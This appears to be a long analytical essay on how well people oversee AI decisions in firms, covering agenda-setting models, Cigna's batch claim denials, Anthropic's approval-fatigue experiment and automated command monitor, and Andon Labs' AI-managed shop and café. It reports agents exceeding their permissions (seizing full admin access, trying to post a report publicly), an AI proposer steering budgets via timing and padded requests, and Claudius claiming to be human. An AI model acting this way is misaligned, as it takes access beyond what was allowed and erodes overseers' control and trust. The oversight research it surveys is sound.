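If the manager gains 5 by being right, loses 15 by being wrong and loses 2 by thinking, the last term is 0.1, so the manager accepts a system that is right 85% of the time even though the manager alone would be right 94% of the time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb similarly conclude in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. Slides from 2017 with the same title already had a heading for "real machine authority" and considered a person whose judgement worsens as they monitor more situations.

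Paying employees for accuracy would give them a reason to check, but it becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier arithmetic, who stops 60% of bad orders at 20 euros' worth of effort per check, receives a bonus for every order that turns out right. Checking raises the chance of a bonus only when the AI has made a mistake. If 5% of its proposals are wrong, the bonus has to be at least 667 euros per order to make checking worth the effort. If 1% are wrong, it has to be at least 3,333 euros, which is more than the 2,000 euros that a bad order costs the distributor.

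Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem affects every payment scheme based only on how often the final work is correct. If the bonus simply rises with the number of correct tasks, the payment needed grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that firms may reasonably respond by delaying adoption, choosing less reliable AI, or relying on AI entirely and accepting occasional failures.

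Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in the system's proposals. If it corrupts 2% of them and pays 1,667 euros for each planted error that the reviewer corrects, the reviewer expects to earn 20 euros per order by checking, however rare the system's own mistakes are. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer may learn to look only for the fakes.

Planting errors makes the reviewer attentive but doesn't make the checks profitable. In the earlier calculation, a check costs 20 euros and prevents an average loss of only 12 euros when 1% of proposals are wrong. A distributor that planted errors would therefore be paying a known price for human control, an expense its rival in Cork would not have.

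Surprisingly little research examines who decides. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on workplaces that combine people and technology and found that only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

### When the approver knows everything

In these models, people lose control only because they know too little. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows that approvers can lose control even when they know everything, if only the other side can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal model public bodies that draw up a budget and put it to a vote. Voters can accept or reject the budget, and if they reject it, a fallback budget applies. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposing body the agenda setter.

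At the distributor, suppose the AI system proposes next year's marketing budget. The manager wants 1 million euros, and likes a budget less the further it is from that amount in either direction. The system's objective is to increase sales, and a budget of 1.8 million euros would serve it best. If the manager rejects the proposal, the budget goes back to 400,000 euros.

The manager wants a budget of 10, and the budget stays at 4 if the manager rejects the AI system's proposal. Because 16 is as far from 10 as 4 is, the manager will accept anything up to 16, so the AI system can obtain 16. The manager understands the budget perfectly and can veto any proposal, yet ends up no better off than if nobody had proposed anything.

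The outcome depends heavily on the fallback, which is what the firm is left with if the manager rejects the proposal. If the fallback is 9, the manager will accept at most 11, so the system gets 11. If it is 2 or less, the system gets the full 18. If it is 10 or more, the manager refuses any increase.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a community voting on whether to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes a department justify its whole budget each time and not just changes from last year's, could strengthen the departments it was meant to restrain, because approvers would accept a large budget to avoid having none. The distributor's family might adopt zero-base budgeting to keep the AI system in check and end up with a marketing budget of 18.

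Oregon offered a possible test because the fallback for many of its school districts depended on what they had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a small 1916 base would have larger budgets in the 1970s, but they had not yet finished testing this.

In their model, the law sets the fallback and the setter cannot change it. Inside a firm, the fallback often depends on when a proposal arrives. If the AI system submits the spring order for inner tubes in January, the manager can reject it and still find another supplier. If it submits the order with only a week of stock left, rejecting it means losing sales. The system might delay for an innocent reason, such as waiting for better demand figures, but the delay still makes the order harder to reject.

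A right to amend the proposal can help the manager more than a veto. If the manager can change 16 to 10 without effort, the budget will be 10. If working out an alternative is as unwelcome to the manager as a budget 2 units from the ideal, the system can get 12, since the manager would rather accept 12 than do the work. If it is as unwelcome as a budget 6 units from the ideal, perhaps because nobody has drawn up a marketing budget for years, the system gets 16, just as it would if the manager had only a veto.

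If the fallback stays at 4, the manager gains nothing by waiting for a second proposal from the same AI system, because the last proposal will still be for 16. The chance to propose twice could even help the system, which could ask for 18 first and reduce the request to 16 only if the manager objected. If the manager opens six randomly chosen items in a batch of 200, a request for 18 has a 97% chance of going through unread. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, analyse how a setter can exploit a sequence of elections.

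A proposal from someone else is more useful. If the sales director suggests a budget of 12, the manager will no longer accept 16, and the system can get at most 12. A second copy of the same system would not help, because both copies would have the same objective and neither would advance it by proposing a smaller budget. Two suppliers paid only when the manager chose their proposal would have a reason to undercut each other. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to set the agenda would bring budgets all the way to what the middle voter wants.

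An AI system could behave like a school board that wants to spend as much as possible, even without planning to. If developers trained it to raise sales, using records of which budgets managers had approved, it could end up proposing the most that managers would accept. But the distributor, unlike Oregon's voters, can rewrite the agenda setter's objective. If the manager could state exactly what makes 10 the right budget, the system would propose 10 and the conflict would disappear. The manager would have to know this in advance and update the instructions as the business changed.

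### Boards have always ratified

Defenders of delegation can answer that none of this is new, since boards of directors have always approved what executives put in front of them. The evidence supports them on this point. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) analysed a year of full board and committee minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The meetings dealt with 2,459 issues, 1,422 of which ended in a decision. The directors saw more than one option on about 1% of issues and disagreed with the chief executive in about 3% of votes.

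In these figures the directors look like the distributor's manager on a Monday morning, but they also asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on another 8%, for example by revising the terms of a lease before approving it. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes. The minutes would not show any influence the directors had outside the meetings, for example if a chief executive sounded them out beforehand and dropped a proposal they disliked. The companies may also be unusual, because ministers appointed their directors and reappointment did not depend on how well the companies did.

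Those boards and committees also made only about 130 decisions per company in a year, fewer than the distributor's manager approves in one batch. A manager who disagreed with the AI system as often as those boards disagreed with their chief executives would have rejected about five of Monday's two hundred items, but this manager opened only six.

The comparison with boards also leaves out who ends up with the authority. When a board approves everything its chief executive proposes, real authority passes to the chief executive, so a person still runs the company even though the owners may have lost control. If the purchasing manager approves everything the AI system proposes, no one at the distributor has real authority over purchasing any longer. Precedent can justify the family in trusting proposals it doesn't examine, but it doesn't show that people are still deciding. Someone who cares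 only about the owners' control will see no difference between the two cases, because the family is equally uninformed in both.

### What makes ratification effective

Boards can approve nearly everything and still have some control, because they can influence what management proposes in other ways. One is to get information that doesn't come from the people they supervise, which Fama and Jensen thought essential. Another is to get involved early. Aghion and Tirole point out that directors who wait for the annual report usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to learn enough to object.

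A second source of control is having another proposal to choose from. The Israeli boards almost never had one, so a board can evidently manage without a choice at each meeting. It helps that the directors could ask for changes or appoint a different chief executive with different plans.

The power to dismiss may matter most, because a board can use it by judging results, without understanding any particular proposal. Four chief executives left their companies during the period Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. In a summary of the research, they report that the board had clearly forced out two of the four, though outsiders could not have known this from public information. Judging by results works best where results are easy to measure. Aghion and Tirole cite a description of General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office ran its mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses and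 gave them little other attention. It was closely involved in newer businesses, such as aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to define. The distributor could likewise judge its AI system's orders for inner tubes by sales and leftover stock, but would find its hiring harder to judge.

Firing an AI system is legally easier for a bicycle-parts distributor than firing a chief executive, because the distributor only has to end a contract. But the threat of dismissal affects only the supplier, which may not worry about losing such a small customer.

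The four stages leave the distributor's managers with different amounts of each kind of control.

| Stage | Independent information | Other proposals | Power to dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI analyses | Own enquiries, suppliers, warehouse staff | The manager's own plan | Stop using the forecasts |
| 2. AI proposes | Calls about doubtful orders | The manager can still draft an alternative | Go back to drafting orders |
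| 3. Batch approval | Only for the few items the manager opens | Rarely any, given two hundred items | Needs spare staff or another system |
| 4. AI acts | Sales, stock counts and complaints, after the event | None, unless the firm pays for them | Legal right unchanged, but needs a replacement |

Alternative proposals disappear first, because the distributor bought the AI system to draw up proposals. Independent information lasts longer, since the warehouse foreman still counts boxes and repair shops still complain, but by the last stage it arrives only after the system has acted. The formal power to dismiss the system remains to the end, though using it depends on whether someone else can take over the work.

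To keep more of this control, the distributor could pay for a person or a second supplier's system to prepare an independent plan for a sample of orders, and compare it with the AI system's proposal. Matthew Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* gives a rule for combining the two, which takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and a reference that the firm has validated separately. The AI's weight increases as evidence of its reliability builds up. If the system proposed 6,000 inner tubes, the reference was 4,000 and the AI's weight was 0.8, the distributor would order 5,600.

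With a weight of 1, the firm follows the AI system and could be tempted to stop producing the reference to save money. It would then have no independent figure to return to if the system began to do badly. A manager could still cancel the contract, but would have no basis for changing 6,000 to another number.

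## How closely people check the machine decisions they approve

Cigna, an American health insurer, had doctors handle patients' claims much like the invented manager who approves two hundred orders with one button. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

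### Doctors who signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares each claim with a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which the company accepts them, and marks the mismatches. A medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna, then signs the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they did this without opening patients' files, and one said that fifty denials took ten seconds. An internal scorecard listed 121,000 denials by one medical director in the first two months of 2022.

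Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing a small claim used to cost Cigna more than paying it, so the company paid. Signing refusals in bulk made them cheap, and Muney said that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. At five minutes a claim, those two months of refusals would have kept more than seventy doctors busy full time.

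Patients could appeal, though Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One reversal doesn't show how often PxDx was wrong, and neither would the appeals as a whole, because patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who just pay the bill.

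Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a longer statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna says that the review takes place after treatment and so denies nobody care, that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim, and that such reviews are standard in the industry. It also says that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm".

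PxDx is much simpler than the AI systems that firms now buy. But if the former employees are right, the doctors added nothing to the decisions they signed, and would have added nothing even if the software had been far more sophisticated. Without the patient's file, they had no independent information that could have given them a reason to disagree.

The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that the plans' wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes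 the button". He also let a claim under California law proceed. That law lets only a competent licensed professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

The ruling was only a partial win for the patients. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found, on Cigna's evidence, that the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx.

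A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

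### Programmers who approve an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate might also be sensible, since most commands are harmless.

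Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse clearly dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with such a command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the request did no damage. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after fifty or more requests they stopped about 5%. The distributor's purchasing manager would reach the fiftieth item a quarter of the way through Monday's batch.

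Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automated check, a separate AI model that reviews what the agent is about to do. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including all but six of those the testers had refused, so a firm that kept both safeguards would have stopped 943. Human approval after an automated check adds very little if the person approving pays as little attention as these testers did.

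The testers were working on somebody else's project in an artificial environment, and programmers might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the software blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. In the earlier post, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

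Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It benefits when the agent can work for hours without interruption, and it reports that business users who adopted the automatic mode submitted about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is a reason to want the experiment repeated independently. But the post also recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and the earlier post acknowledges that the automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully.

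Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

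### Plans and steps

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. A plan arrives before the work starts, describes it in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion on. A request to run one command comes in the middle of a task and may be the eightieth of the day. The difference in rejection rates does not necessarily mean that people control the plans and merely approve the steps.

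I'd put this more cautiously in the distributor's case, because a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. The user may have changed their mind or wanted a different style. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. But the 39% does show that people are willing to say no, and that approving nearly everything isn't a fixed habit.

Approving a plan gives a person less control the more the plan leaves open. Anthropic describes three cases in which its automated check stopped an agent inside the company. In one, an employee asked for access to read billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Most reviewers would probably approve a plan to arrange billing access or upload a report, because the plan would not mention the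 dangerous step.

Under this approach, the distributor's purchasing manager might spend a day on the season's buying plan, deciding how much stock to hold and which factories to use, and then leave the two hundred weekly orders to the AI system. This would give the manager more control than now, provided the orders follow from the plan. If the plan's only instruction is to "keep costs down", the system could drop a supplier the firm has used for thirty years and still be following the plan.

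Cigna's managers had control of this kind. In 2014 they considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 refused claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and noted that it would create "a negative customer experience". They then added the test. People made that decision, but according to the former employees, no person made the thousands of individual decisions that followed. Cigna's patients had a particular reason to object, because their plans promised a doctor's judgement on each case, whereas a repair shop that buys inner tubes has no such promise.

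### Managers who review drafts

A manager who signs off a budget has more time for it than programmers and claims reviewers have for each of the hundreds of small items they approve, and might be expected to check it more closely. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 people and analysed the results of the 813 who completed an experiment and passed an attention check. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), dates it to January 2026.

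Each manager had twenty minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors, either job descriptions or budget reports depending on the manager's field. Only the introduction differed between groups. About a third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, and the rest read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

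Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews using F1, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's objections that were correct. A perfect review scores 1, and the managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work averaged 0.48. The time limit explains part of the low average, but most of them were senior people doing a familiar kind of task, and they had far longer than 1.2 seconds.

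The label made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample, but it did matter among the 23% of surveyed managers who said their firms already list AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. In this group, the average review score was 0.44 when the work was labelled as an AI tool's and about 0.07 (16%) lower when it was labelled as an AI employee's. With the AI employee label, managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Labelling the work as a human employee's produced no comparable fall in review quality.

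Managers who checked the AI employee's work less well were also more likely to want somebody else to check it. When asking for further review was free, 98% of the comparison group did so. In a second version, asking for help earned managers money if they had missed more than half of the errors and lost them money otherwise. At firms with AI agents on their organization charts, half of the managers asked for help with work labeled as an AI tool's, and labeling it as an AI employee's raised that share by 22 percentage points. Emma Wiles said in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article in the trade publication HCAMag, that these managers were "kicking it down the road". A firm could end up with several people approving a document that none of them had read properly.

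The result for this group is suggestive but fragile. If 23% of the 813 worked at such firms, there were fewer than 200 of them, or around sixty for each label. These firms also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI than others, though Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not reproduce the pattern. Popular accounts have left out that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. For example, the consultancy BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by its employees Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), reports 18% fewer errors caught under the AI-employee label without this qualification.

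In an older field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. The recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, because they put in less effort. Athey and colleagues had predicted this effect.

People can fail to check machine decisions even when they are neither lazy nor too trusting. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the benefits and costs of checking without bias, and finds that tiny differences in the ability to check can produce sharply different behaviour. Suppose 2% of orders are bad, a bad order costs 2,000 euros, and a check costs 20. A manager who would spot 51% of bad orders saves an average of 20.40 euros per check, so she checks every order and stops about half of the bad ones. A manager who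 would spot 49% saves only 19.60 per check, so she checks nothing and stops no bad orders.

Not every study finds that quality suffers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled some of the standard enquiries by itself, and people could intervene. Service became faster, with no material change in quality. This may be because the workers caught the agent's mistakes or because the agent made few mistakes on the routine chats it was allowed to handle, and an average over all the chats cannot separate these explanations.

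### Why a low override rate proves little

Most firms do not run experiments on their managers, but they can easily measure the override rate. Suppose the distributor's managers rejected 8% of the AI system's orders last year and 1.6% this year. The system's supplier could say that its software has improved, and a worried member of the family could say that the managers have stopped reading the orders.

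Both explanations fit the figures exactly. If the managers never reject a good order, then

override rate = AI error rate × catch rate.

Last year 10% of the orders were wrong and the managers caught 80% of those, so they rejected 8% of all orders. If the software now gets only 2% wrong and the managers still catch 80% of the errors, they reject 1.6%. They also reject 1.6% if the software still gets 10% wrong but they now catch only 16% of the errors. The wrong orders they approve make up 0.4% of all orders in the first case and 8.4% in the second.

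| Per 10,000 orders | Attentive managers, better software | Inattentive managers, same software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders proposed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 16% |
| Orders rejected | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong orders that go through | 40 | 840 |

The inattentive managers let through twenty-one times as many bad orders, but the firm's approval records would look the same in both cases. Anthropic's approval figures, 93% in the earlier post and 97% in the later one, are also ambiguous. Agents may have become more reliable, users may have become less careful, or users may have stopped requiring approval for the commands they cared about least. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for some commands.

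The time people spend on each decision is somewhat better evidence, but it can only rule out careful review, not confirm it. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that short rules out careful review of most claims. A manager who spends four minutes on an order may be calling the factory about it or doing something unrelated. Firms may not want slower reviews anyway. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

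To find the catch rate, a firm has to know which proposals are wrong before people review them. The simplest way is to plant wrong ones, as Anthropic and Wiles and colleagues did. The distributor could add two bad orders to each weekly batch, about a hundred a year. Attentive managers would stop around eighty of these and inattentive ones around sixteen, a gap too large to be luck. The firm could then use the catch rate to calculate the software's error rate. If managers catch 80% of bad orders and reject 1.6% of all the software's orders, the software must get about 2% wrong.

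The managers will also reject some good orders, and the firm would need to count those separately, for instance by having a second person recheck a sample of rejections. If the managers approved a planted order, the firm would have to withdraw it before it reached a factory. Smaller changes in the catch rate take longer to detect. With a hundred planted errors, a catch rate of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so a slow decline from 80% to 75% could go unnoticed for years.

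Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. They can show whether the purchasing manager notices an order for 60,000 inner tubes instead of 6,000. They are less useful when the marketing budget is a little bigger every year than the family would have chosen, because each budget is defensible and there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. A manager could catch nearly all the planted errors and still accept whatever the AI system recommended on such questions.

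### When people overrule too often

A high override rate can be just as misleading. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images with help from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. Some had reason to worry about how others would see their use of the AI, although no money depended on it. They followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the rest, and their accuracy was 78.2%, compared with about 80.9%. The answers they preferred to the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. Replacing an 85% chance of being right with a 25% chance in 4.5% of cases accounts for almost exactly the 2.7-point difference.

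Managers may have stronger reasons than these participants to be seen disagreeing, since a manager who approves everything looks easy to replace. A firm that set a target for overrides to keep its managers alert would add to the temptation. Suppose the distributor required them to reject 5% of orders when only 1% were bad. Out of 10,000 orders they would have to reject 500, at least 400 of them good. Even if they caught all 100 bad orders and saved 2,000 euros on each, rejecting 400 good orders at a cost of 500 euros each would cancel out the 200,000 euros saved.

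Judges, who have no such targets, overrule algorithms quite often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk assessment 70% of the time. Laboratory studies in the review suggest that overruling often makes decisions worse. In one, people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. In sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges would depart from the advice, a pattern that may partly reflect bias.

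These judges had more control over their decisions than Cigna's doctors apparently had over theirs, and many of them would have done better with less. People can control a firm and still run it badly, though in a competitive market such a firm may not last long enough for their control to matter.

Some judges did beat the algorithm. A statistical model with extra information predicted these judges' decisions better and the less successful judges' decisions worse, which suggests that the better judges were using something relevant that the algorithm lacked. The equivalent at the distributor would be a purchasing manager who rejects an order because the factory's owner sounded evasive on the phone. That manager might overrule the AI system on only three or four orders in a batch of two hundred, which is the same override rate as a manager who rejected three or four at random.

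## Shops and companies announced as run by an AI

A firm can also look more automated than it is. Since 2025 several small businesses have opened with an AI system as the announced boss, while people still made some of the most important decisions. The best known is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 under an AI agent called Luna. If the announcement were literally true, the shop would have no human managers at all, which would put it beyond the distributor's fourth stage.

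Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, tests AI models for the companies that develop them. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes its product as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", so the startup benefits when newspapers report that an AI runs a shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. But Andon Labs also published many of the details that cast doubt on whether an AI runs the shop.

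### Sorting the shop's decisions

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna's post from its second week, *On Running a Real Business*, describes placing orders and setting schedules without approval, and taking problems to "the Board".

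Luna's mistakes are better evidence than its successes that it was in control. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on the shop floor. It is hard to imagine anybody at Andon Labs approving that order, so probably nobody reviewed it.

People made other decisions, including whether to open a shop, in which city, and with what budget and aim. Andon Labs' team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. The company also requires customers to phone Luna to pay. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* explains that this isn't technically necessary, but Andon Labs wants people to experience buying from an AI. In June two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee at the counter wasn't allowed to take cash or cards, the purchase took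 about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The Next Web presents this as evidence that AI is unreliable. It does show that, but the sale also failed because of a rule that people had made.

Andon Labs kept a third group of decisions because software cannot legally sign a lease or employ anyone. The company employs all the staff on guaranteed pay, and Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by the words "for now". Andon Market's website wrongly describes the shop as "AI-owned" and attributes its motto to "Luna, Owner".

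| Area | Luna | People at Andon Labs | Andon Labs as a legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Brand, opening hours | Whether to open, budget, aim | Tenant for three years |
| Trading | Stock, prices, suppliers | Significant purchases, payment through Luna | Owes whatever Luna spends on the card |
| Staff | Interviews, choice of staff, schedules, warnings | Prompt for a dismissal and its review | Employer |

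### The dismissal in August

In mid-August Andon Labs reported that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Pieced together from The Next Web's account and two shorter ones, the events ran as follows:

1. Luna wrote a staff handbook with an attendance policy in the spring, and later lost track of it.
2. For months Luna warned the employee and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract.
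3. People at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna suggested a formal warning. After further guidance it recommended dismissal, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
5. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Barmann describes the last step slightly differently, saying that Luna informed the employee and the other staff. Both versions could be true if people handled the contract and Luna wrote the messages.

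Luna would apparently have kept sending warnings without the prompt in step 3, so people determined at least the timing. The guidance in step 4 matters more. If Andon Labs only pointed out a rule that Luna had missed, Luna was applying its own policy and made the recommendation itself. If Andon Labs hinted that a warning was not enough, people made the decision and Luna wrote it up. Barmann suspects that people led Luna to its answer. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, which suggests he had little doubt about the right outcome.

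Many reports left this out. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the shop's AI fired the worker and attributes the shop's financial losses to the AI's decisions. The founders had expected those losses, and told reporters in the shop's first week that they did not expect it to be lucrative (SFist, 2026). KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) still introduced the story on 2 December as the first time an AI had fired a human.

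This case is the reverse of Cigna's, because an AI got the credit for a dismissal that people prompted, reviewed and carried out. In both cases, we can't tell from the name on the decision who made it.

There is a case for the headlines. An employee lost a job on an agent's recommendation, and for most of the four months before that, only Luna supervised the employee. But Luna's authority was weak even then. It once approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card, then withdrew its approval, and the employee bought them anyway. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview, so people had good reason to keep reviewing its staffing choices.

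Luna's limits in August may also be a poor guide to what it can do now. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, takes the episode as a sign that agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. At the time, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but KQED's photograph of the shop's counter shows a screen naming Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. Andon Labs seems to have replaced the manager and kept the name Luna. The distributor's family could do the same by changing the model behind its purchasing system, and the distributor's official records would show no change of management.

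### The café and the vending machines

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona in charge that runs on Google's Gemini. The company signed the lease and gave Mona a budget and "full operational authority", in the words of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants and made the job offers. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Petersson says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers", though Andon Labs calls the café a "controlled experiment".

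In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers can see Mona's strangest purchases. The baristas had enough information to judge the orders independently, as managers must if they are to control what they approve, but they had no right to reject an order before it arrived.

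The Swedish café and the San Francisco shop were both still losing money in September, with high rents and staff costs, according to technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own post. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that the café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, mostly because of setup costs. Luna had predicted that the San Francisco shop would make a profit within three months of opening, which the founders already thought unlikely when KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported it.

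The vending machines have done better, and by the end of 2025 the best models could run them at a profit, according to technews. Earlier that year, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines, whose agents made all the business decisions. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. At the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded another machine to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, as Il Sole 24 Ore recounts.

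People did much of the work behind this improvement. For the office shop's second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed newer models, rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave it new tools. A board can find its chief executive better assistants without running the company, but rewriting the instructions that a manager follows all day comes closer to doing the manager's job. The two companies could rewrite Claudius's instructions whenever they liked.

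Andon Labs exists to observe AI-run businesses, and with only seven vending machines, its staff could read almost every conversation between an agent and a customer. Even at that scale, they couldn't keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another, so the company set other AI agents to watch for trouble.

### Businesses without human help

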